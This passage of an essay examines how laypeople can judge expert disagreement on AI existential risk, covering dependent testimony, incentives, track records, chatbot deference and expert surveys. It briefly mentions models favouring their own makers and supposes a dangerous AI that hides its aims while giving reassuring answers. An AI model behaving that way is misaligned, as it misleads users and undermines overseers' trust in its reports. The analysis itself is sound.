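In the AI debate it's also unclear what counts as an answer. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the opposite forecasts of Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who thinks the fears are baseless, to two independent disputes. One is whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content, and the other is whether the story of an AI system escaping control makes sense. When Andreessen objects that a claim is untestable, a novice judging the debate has to decide whether that defeats the claim or merely changes the subject, and philosophers of science disagree about that too.

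Bad conduct is easier to spot. Grundmann thinks novices should stop trusting experts who misrepresent their opponents, cite only favourable evidence or avoid peer review. But many honest people are wrong, so good conduct is only weak evidence that an expert is right. This test would not have helped a novice choose between the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

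### When a second opinion adds nothing

The number of experts on each side, which surveys try to measure, can mislead because some experts may only be repeating others. Goldman demonstrates this with likelihood ratios. Suppose the claim H is that developers will lose control of advanced AI. An expert called Anna would warn of this with a probability of 60% if H is true and 20% if it is false, so her warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. Then a second expert, Ben, gives the same warning. The ratio for the two warnings together is

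The likelihood ratio for Anna's and Ben's warnings together is [P(Anna warns, given H) / P(Anna warns, given not-H)] × [P(Ben warns, given Anna's warning and H) / P(Ben warns, given Anna's warning and not-H)].

The first factor is 3. The second depends on how Ben reached his opinion. The last column of the table shows the result for a novice who starts with a credence of 5% in H.

| Ben's route to his warning | Ben's factor | Both warnings together | Credence rises from 5% to |
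|---|---|---|---|
| He studied the question separately and is as reliable as Anna | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 9 | 32% |
| He checked Anna's reasons and might have caught a mistake | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 4.5 | 19% |
| He repeats whatever Anna says | 1 / 1 = 1 | 3 | 14% |

The novice would also reach 14% with Anna's warning alone, so Ben's echo adds nothing. Even if he follows her only eight times in ten, whether she is right or wrong, his factor is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Adding a thousand people who do the same would therefore leave the novice at 14%.

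Something like this probably happens on both sides of the AI debate. According to an essay in UnHerd, much of Anthropic's intellectual foundation comes from the "rationalists", a community that was warning about AI long before today's chatbots existed. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic, so their warnings are weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be. Christiano's warning adds more, because his earlier, calmer view suggests that he did not accept every alarming argument he heard. On the other side, if a programmer dismisses the risk because LeCun does, the programmer's opinion adds little evidence to LeCun's.

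David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that an opinion can count as extra evidence without being independent. He holds that Goldman's formal proof to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Followers choose whom to follow, which is one reason to doubt that independence is required. If good programmers tend to recognise sound judgement, then the number who follow Bengio is some evidence that he is reliable, even if none of them has checked his reasons. The novice should then give Bengio's own warning a ratio above 3.

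Coady still finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, the first few people act on their own evidence, and later ones copy them and ignore what they know themselves. A hundred people may then agree because of what two of them knew. Coady defends siding with the majority of experts only with qualifications, and Goldman also accepts it when nearly all experts agree and have reached their views at least partly independently. Experts on AI risk are far from that level of agreement.

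### Prizes and past successes

Degrees and prizes show what experts think of each other. Goldman points out that they certify command of the methods and facts that the examiners consider basic to their field. A Turing Award for work on neural networks is therefore good evidence that the winner understands them, but no institution examines people in how AI might take over the world. Awards also recognise past work, so they don't guarantee that the winner's later views are sound. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, who made his name as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

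Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, since non-experts may later be able to check claims that only experts can judge now. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something.

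AI researchers can build a record of this kind on smaller questions. Carlsmith's early description of "warning shots" counts in his favour, for example. But someone can predict the next incident well and still be wrong about whether the incidents will end in disaster. Similarly, Levy points out that a driver can tell that a mechanic's new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Safety researchers who prevent a failure will have the same trouble showing that it would otherwise have happened.

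Even perfect records might not help as much as Goldman hoped. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang used a computer to simulate scientists trying to find out how often a coin lands heads. Each one tosses the coin, predicts the next result and sees how accurate everyone's predictions have been. They differ in how carefully they reason, how much they rely on others and how many advisers they consult. In one version, they rate each other but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt some of the beliefs of those with the best records. The scientists in the second version settled too early on the opinions of a few. They ended up less accurate, and reputation was a poorer guide to who was really good.

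If researchers defer early to a few celebrated colleagues, outsiders who trust the most celebrated ones also adopt their mistakes. A simulation with coins can't show that this has happened in AI research, but it gives a reason to be cautious about using fame to decide whom to trust.

### What the experts stand to gain

Experts' interests are often the easiest evidence for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap might arise because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs, but the gap is wide enough to justify some suspicion.

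Both sides of the AI debate have money at stake. Huang's company, Nvidia, would lose sales if governments restricted AI. LeCun worked for Meta for years and has since founded an AI company. On the other side, safety researchers depend on salaries and grants that would shrink if people stopped worrying, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. The motives of AI company heads who warn about the technology are harder to judge. The UnHerd essay reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the law to make big AI companies disclose how they test their models for safety. He may be sincere, but such a law would also cost less for a company that already does this, and warning that AI is frighteningly powerful can help advertise it.

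Reputation matters as much as money for people who are already rich or famous. Yudkowsky has warned of an AI catastrophe for most of his adult life, and LeCun has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". Either would be embarrassed to admit he was wrong. A person's claim is not evidence if they would make it whether or not it was true.

Statements are therefore more informative when the speaker gives something up to make them. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon also resigned from his job. Their resignations make it hard to believe that they were warning people for the pay. They could still be mistaken,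 as people who make sacrifices for a cause often are.

Selection can bias a whole field even when everyone in it is honest. Suppose 1,000 students could go into AI, and 100 of them already fear that it will end in disaster. Fifty of those 100 go into safety research, along with 18 of the other 900. Nearly three-quarters of safety researchers were then afraid before they studied anything. If the other 50 fearful students choose careers outside AI, nobody who builds AI will have started out afraid. A novice who consulted both professions would find that they disagreed deeply, even though neither had discovered anything to support its view. The real numbers are unknown, but people who expect a technology to kill everyone are presumably more willing to work on preventing that than on building the technology.

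Views that people came to after choosing their careers are less open to this objection. Hinton had thought that machines cleverer than people were decades away, and he became alarmed after a lifetime of building neural networks. Christiano also became more worried this year. But a researcher at a big AI company says in the UnHerd essay that language models have made him much less worried about AI running out of control and more worried about misuse, though he still wants a lot more safety research. He is unnamed, and the difference in publicity is probably typical, since a famous scientist who resigns in alarm gets far more news coverage than one who becomes calmer and keeps working. Counting the changes of mind reported in newspapers would therefore overstate the movement towards alarm.

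### Does it take an expert to choose one?

Levy thinks that Goldman's criteria are sensible but can't serve their purpose, because using any of them well takes much of the expertise that a non-expert lacks. Independence is the clearest example. Scientists routinely rely on each other, and a biologist who accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust is doing nothing wrong. The acceptable amount of reliance varies between specialisms, so only someone who knows the specialism can tell whether its members are sharing knowledge or following a fashion. When a sceptic accuses AI safety researchers of groupthink, an outsider has no good way to check.

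On Levy's account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and the Nobel committee will extend that trust to Hinton, while someone who distrusts universities and admires entrepreneurs will trust Jensen Huang. Both can truthfully say they looked at credentials, but neither has an independent reason to think their original trust was well placed. Levy considers his advice to "trust well" correct but admits it may not be very useful.

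Levy would rather change the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. When trade spread beyond small towns, buyers no longer knew the sellers, so societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and food laws that made it safer to deal with strangers. Levy wants similar safeguards for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are more visible than charlatans. He warns that governments or companies could abuse the power these safeguards would give them.

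Journalists already do some of this sorting, but they face the novice's problem too. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) writes that reporters often can't assess what experts tell them. A quotation also lets a reporter print a claim while leaving the burden of proof with the person quoted. Readers who compare Hinton with LeCun are comparing two men an editor has chosen for them, perhaps because they disagree so strongly.

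Grundmann offers individuals more guidance than Levy does. He advises them to accept members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense and follow the view on which independent scientists largely agree, but to withdraw this trust if science stops meeting its own standards, such as open competition and freedom from outside interests. Researchers don't broadly agree about AI risk, and much of the most advanced research happens inside companies that have products to sell and don't publish everything they know. His advice is more useful for narrower claims on which researchers from rival groups agree.

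Levy's argument counts more against people who use the criteria to pick a winner than against those who want only a slightly better estimate. A novice who assigns a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the warnings from people who resigned would raise a credence of 5% to about 7%, and a mistake about the ratio does limited damage. Levy's main examples are also disputes such as climate change, in which one side trusts the wrong institutions, whereas the institutions that most people trust have honoured scientists on both sides of the AI debate. Someone who extends that trust consistently will therefore divide it between the two sides.

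A non-expert can ask which part of the claim an expert is qualified to speak about, and can give ten people who cite the same essay little more weight than one. They can also write down what each side expects to happen in the next year or two and later compare it with what happened, which gradually turns claims only experts can assess into claims anyone can check. None of this will tell them whether Hinton or LeCun is right. How much a divided body of experts should move someone who already has an opinion is a separate problem.

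### Rutherford's "moonshine"

The UnHerd essay compares today's novice with an educated person in the early 1930s who wonders whether splitting atoms could power cities or blow them up. The chemist Frederick Soddy had argued in 1909 that it could release enough energy for either. Ernest Rutherford, his former collaborator and the greatest nuclear physicist of the time, disagreed. Physicists had already released energy by firing protons at lithium, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it produced. In 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from these transformations was "talking moonshine". The next day, according to the essay, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. Atomic bombs based on this reaction destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki twelve years later.

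Goldman's criteria would not have helped the novice choose correctly between Rutherford and Soddy. Both had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Rutherford had the better record as an experimenter. Rutherford was even right about the method he was discussing, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one. Soddy didn't know of one either. The essay concludes that the novice should have been very uncertain, and therefore a bit scared, and that novices should feel the same about AI now.

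That advice may be sound, but Rutherford's remark does little to support it. People remember the remark because it turned out to be so wrong. If eminent scientists had dismissed 1,000 alarming or exciting ideas and been right about 98% of them, an essayist could still choose from 20 embarrassing quotations. Nuclear physics also provides an example of experts rightly dismissing a danger. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. To learn how often experts are wrong to dismiss a danger, someone would have to collect the forgotten dismissals as well as the famous ones. Rutherford's mistake does show that a leading scientist's confidence, or a resemblance to science fiction, is not enough to rule a danger out.

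### Asking an AI system

Many people now ask a chatbot hard questions instead of looking for an expert. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers when that is reasonable. Under a view he calls AI preemptionism, if a system is reliably more accurate than its user, the user should replace their own reasons with its answer, because mixing the two would only bring back the user's mistakes.

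Lange rejects this view, partly because a generally accurate system can still overlook something the user knows, and partly because its errors are hard to notice. It can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, without the hesitation or self-contradiction a human expert may show. Lange would treat a reliable system's output as one strong reason among others. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises research that gives this some support. In one experiment, people who followed an AI's recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who kept thinking about the reasons.

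Lange argues that users should withhold or reconsider their deference to an AI system if the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if they have relevant information that the system probably didn't consider. He expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, and comes closest to accepting narrow ones such as medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical tests. Questions about human extinction fall outside any validated field, because there are no past human extinctions against which to test a chatbot's answers.

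The second condition raises a difficulty specific to this subject, because a person who asks a chatbot about the danger of AI is asking one company's product about the danger of that company's products. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down controversies about their own makers. A score of 1 means that a model is always favourable to its own company and always unfavourable to others, and −1 means the reverse. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored 0.15, a modest bias but enough to matter on a close question.

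Other tests gave less clear results. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to AI as capable as people by 2035, and varied which company was tagged in a social media post on the subject. Two of OpenAI's models gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower estimate when the post tagged Google. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favoured whichever company matched the identity they had just been assigned, even if the company was invented. The bias may therefore depend on a line of instructions that the user never sees.

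The chatbots are not uniformly reassuring. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. The more expensive models gave higher figures, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it widened the stated uncertainty. These answers should not be counted as 241 independent expert opinions in Hinton's favor, because developers train their models on much of the same human writing, including Hinton's interviews and the surveys of his colleagues. If the models repeat the figures they find there whether or not those figures are right, their agreement adds no further evidence, as with Ben and his thousand friends.

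If the worry about AI is correct, the problem will get worse as the systems improve. A safe system might well answer that the risk is low, but so might a dangerous one that conceals its aims, so the likelihood ratio of a reassuring answer would be close to 1. A company could also make its product misleading without making it state anything false. Levy recalls that the tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and a chatbot could similarly direct people towards comforting facts.

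For now, it is safer to use a chatbot to find sources than to decide which expert is right. A user can ask it for the strongest critic of its maker, the experiment behind a claim or the source of a number, and then look these up. Asking chatbots from several companies the same question can reveal a bias towards one company, but not a bias they all share, such as one in favour of people continuing to use AI.

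## Reading surveys of expert opinion

Readers who can't choose between Hinton and LeCun can look instead at a survey of how thousands of researchers answered the same question. To interpret the result, they need to know who received the survey, who responded, how the question was worded, and when the researchers answered it. Suppose an advertisement claims that 80% of dentists recommend a certain toothpaste. The claim is much less impressive if the maker wrote to 1,000 dentists and only 50 replied, if they could tick as many brands as they liked, and if a better toothpaste has come out since.

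A survey's date is especially important for AI because most widely quoted surveys predate the models released in 2025 and 2026.

### The best-known figures

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third round. In October 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 answered. One question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer (the middle one when all the answers are put in order) was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

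The fourth round came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the group invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. AI Impacts asks the question in three wordings. Across all three, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

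A small change in opinion could have doubled the median, because many people give round answers such as 5% or 10%. If 51 people in a group of 101 say 5% and the other 50 say 10%, the median doubles when one person switches from 5% to 10%. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given 10% or more. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion moved.

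In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. A journalist could write "AI researchers are optimistic" or "AI researchers fear catastrophe" from the same data, and both headlines would be accurate.

### What a change of wording does

AI Impacts gives each respondent one of the three wordings at random. One of them limits the question to the next hundred years. In 2023 its median answer was 5%, the same as for the wording with no time limit. Researchers may think nearly all the danger falls within a hundred years, or they may use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", whatever the period.

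The effect is much larger in the group's questions about the pace of progress. In December 2024 the researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation becoming automatable, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure either. Like the college graduates in titotal's example, AI researchers are evidently sensitive to wording, even on a subject much closer to their work than human extinction.

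Critics also object to asking for a probability at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of AI Impacts' question, and cites critics who think a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that governments already act on guesses about the future whenever they decide to speed up or regulate a technology. She prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding. She also says people should treat the results as rough estimates.

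### The people who didn't answer

Only about 10% of the people whom AI Impacts invited in December 2024 replied. The share of the whole group who would have given a figure of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the others would have, to about 95%, if all of them would have. The survey alone can't narrow that range without evidence about whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

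Grace gives several reasons to think that the people who responded in 2023, when the response rate was 15%, resembled those who did not. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The researchers paid participants, which should attract some people without strong feelings about the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace also compared groups that responded at different rates. Women took part about a third less often than average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result.

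Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Safety campaigners' eagerness to respond can't explain this, because people who have barely considered a subject don't campaign about it.

The same finding weakens the survey in another way. If researchers who can't remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% doesn't depend on having studied it. The result is still fairly good evidence of what AI researchers believe, but there is less reason to think their expertise produced the number.

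Other gaps are harder to check. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers know the most capable systems best and have the most money at stake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. They might expect dangerous abilities sooner or worry less about them, so it isn't clear how this would bias the answers.

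### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

Existential risk appears to be a minority concern in a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analysed represent about 4% of those emailed. They did not pay respondents, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

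O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to give a probability. They then sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Existential risk made up 3.4%, which the press has quoted as 3%. They conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology" and call the result a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive.

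The 3% and AI Impacts' 5% measure different things. The 5% is the middle respondent's probability estimate, while the 3% is the share of respondents who put existential risk above every other worry. If you ask a hundred homeowners what worries them most about their house, perhaps three will say fire, but all hundred may think a fire is possible, and most will have insured against one.

AI Impacts' own latest survey contains both kinds of answer. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, and they also rated a list of possible problems over the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. So the two research teams would probably agree that misinformation worries more researchers than extinction does.

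The low figure also depends partly on how finely O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. Even the largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6% of them. "Alignment and control", meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control, had 4.0%, and disempowerment had 1.0%. Adding these two to existential risk gives 8.4%, or slightly less if some answers fell into two categories. That would put loss of control close to misinformation, which had 8.8%.

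Some tension between the surveys remains. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so a researcher who took that chance seriously, and ranked worries by probability multiplied by harm, would find it hard to rank anything above extinction. Most researchers evidently don't rank it first. They may rank worries by how soon or how likely the harm is, as people normally do. Or they may have given the 5% figure only because they were asked for a number, and it may have little connection to what they usually think about. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, but the second would be a good reason to give the 5% less weight.

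### Surveys of people who already worry

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead work on existential risks, asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question wasn't limited to AI, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind.

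Reporting this as "safety leaders put the risk at one in four" would be accurate but would tell readers little about the risk, because hardly anyone who thinks the danger is negligible makes a career of reducing it, gets invited to such a meeting and goes. Nobody in the sample gave less than 5%, which was the median in AI Impacts' 2023 round. In the following round, about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers gave at least 25%. A poll of only that quarter would give a median of at least 25%, even though none of them had learned anything new about AI.

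An audience with no expertise can select itself in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of a gathering at Harvard University, used almost the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. If people who knew more gave higher estimates, this audience would know more than the people who run the safety field. More likely, people who are frightened of AI go to talks about it. The study also mentions a small difference in wording and the more than two years of AI progress between the two surveys.

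The summit's figures are still useful for learning what its participants think. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so even people who have devoted their careers to the problem disagree widely about its size.

### Do sceptics know less about the arguments?

AI safety specialists would say that their opinion should count for more because they have studied the subject and most AI researchers have not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

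The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups differed on two steps in the usual argument for catastrophe: whether AI systems will have goals of their own, and whether people will be able to stop them.

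Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with them. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different aims will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which the detailed results contradict.) Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well, 15% thought people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

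Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't read the research, not because they reject its premises. If so, these sceptics would worry more if they knew more about it.

The causation could just as well run the other way. People who find the danger plausible go on to read about it and learn the vocabulary, while people who find it silly stop after a page. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that doesn't make their predictions reliable. The most concerned participants in Field's data were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, which a sceptic could use to argue the opposite case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

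An experiment can help separate the two interpretations. If ignorance causes scepticism, reading about the risk should reduce it. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages: a summary of the worries by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and Aschenbrenner's scenario raised concern about as much as the magazine article did.

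This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics merely lack information. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Nobody learns a field of research from a text that takes less than five minutes to read, either. But the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project gave people far more to read and also changed few minds.

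### What counts as a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts forecast it under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

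| Catastrophe by the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are median forecasts, so half of the experts gave higher figures and half gave lower ones. The 10% forecast for 2100 equals AI Impacts' latest median but doesn't confirm it, because the two figures measure different things. The 10% forecast assumes rapid progress and concerns mass death, whereas AI Impacts asked its respondents about extinction or lasting disempowerment without telling them how fast AI would advance.

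Someone who accepts both forecasts needs their own estimate of how likely rapid progress is to get an overall figure. If they ignore the possibilities in between, a 25% chance of rapid progress gives 4% by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%), and a 75% chance gives 8%. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one on this scale.

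The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put its probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The 62% is again the middle estimate among the experts, not the share of them who expect such an event.

On this question, the public was less worried than the specialists. But SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that when YouGov polled 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. Taken at face value, the two results would mean that the public thinks AI is more likely to destroy humanity than to kill fifty people. The samples and dates differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from how people were asked to answer. Someone who ticks "somewhat likely"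 to mean "this worries me" may write 10 when asked for a number.

The word "catastrophic" can mislead in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, used the Delphi method to collect the opinions of 272 experts over several rounds. In late 2025, these experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. LEAP's figure of 1% by 2030 is for a global catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people, and LEAP uses the $100 billion threshold for its smaller harm event. The two groups of experts may therefore not disagree much, even though their percentages are far apart.

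### A forecast of what other people will say

The panel's earlier results don't directly give the chance of rapid AI progress, though the institute at first mistakenly presented them as if they did. *Introducing LEAP*, the 2025 post that launched the panel, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a critic's post from that November, pointed out that the experts had instead forecast what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality.

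Two experts can both predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and still believe different things about AI progress. The first thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. The second is sure that progress will be middling but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The probability of rapid progress is therefore 23% for the first expert and close to zero for the second. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panelists.

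The institute had a sensible reason to ask this way. Whether AI progress was "rapid" is partly a matter of opinion, and a vote gives a definite result to check the forecast against. But readers who know only the headline can't tell that anything is wrong, and an organisation that specialises in forecasting made this error. It is worth finding the exact wording of the question before repeating a number from any survey.

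### Answers from before the summer

Researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey 19 months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and LEAP's Wave 9 closed about a month before it. Opinion can change a lot in 19 months. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from about 2060 to 2047, and then to 2042 a year later.

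The technology publication Cybernews ran a small, more recent survey. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian news site Playtech, reports that 103 AI researchers responded between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

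Almost 40% of Cybernews' 103 respondents wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred a slower pace over the next five years, and another 34% preferred a faster one. The difference between the 40% and the earlier 34% is surprisingly small after such an alarming summer, but it is weak evidence of how opinion changed. The questions were not the same, and with so few respondents the 40% could be off by about nine percentage points through chance alone, even if Cybernews had picked them at random.

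### What a head count can settle

The table puts the surveys in order of fieldwork, except that Field's is placed by its year of publication.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of AI papers (15% of those invited) | October 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers (7.6% started) | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
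| AI Impacts, fourth round, reported by Portfolio | 1,580 authors of AI papers (10% replied) | December 2024 | As in 2023 | Median 10% |
| Field | 111 AI experts (about 10%) | Published 2025 | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agreed |
| YouGov, reported by SmarterArticles | 1,770 American adults | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely |
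| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 invited participants | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| LEAP Wave 9, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | Probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
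| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk within five years | 30% "very plausible" |

A low response rate makes it hard to know what share of a field holds an opinion, but the answers still show that some experts hold it, whatever the nonrespondents think. In December 2024, about 760 published researchers (51% of 1,489) put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. That is enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction. About 1,100 researchers in the same round put the chance below 25%, which contradicts the claim that AI scientists expect the technology to destroy us.

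Counting expert opinions can't show how large the risk is. Doctors answering a poll can draw on what they have seen happen to earlier patients, but a poll of 2,000 AI researchers mostly collects impressions, and respondents who merely repeat their colleagues' impressions add no evidence. The median answer in December 2024 was 10%, but nothing in the survey shows that people who say 10% judge such risks better than people who say 0.1% or 50%.

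## Checking forecasters against their record

Most researchers who give a probability in a survey never find out how good their probabilities are. People who forecast hundreds of near-term events do, because they can soon compare their forecasts with what happened. As Goldman argued, a layperson can use this kind of track record without knowing the subject, and it may be the best evidence they can get. It is reliable only if the forecaster wrote down every forecast beforehand and nobody left out the failures.

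### How to score a forecast

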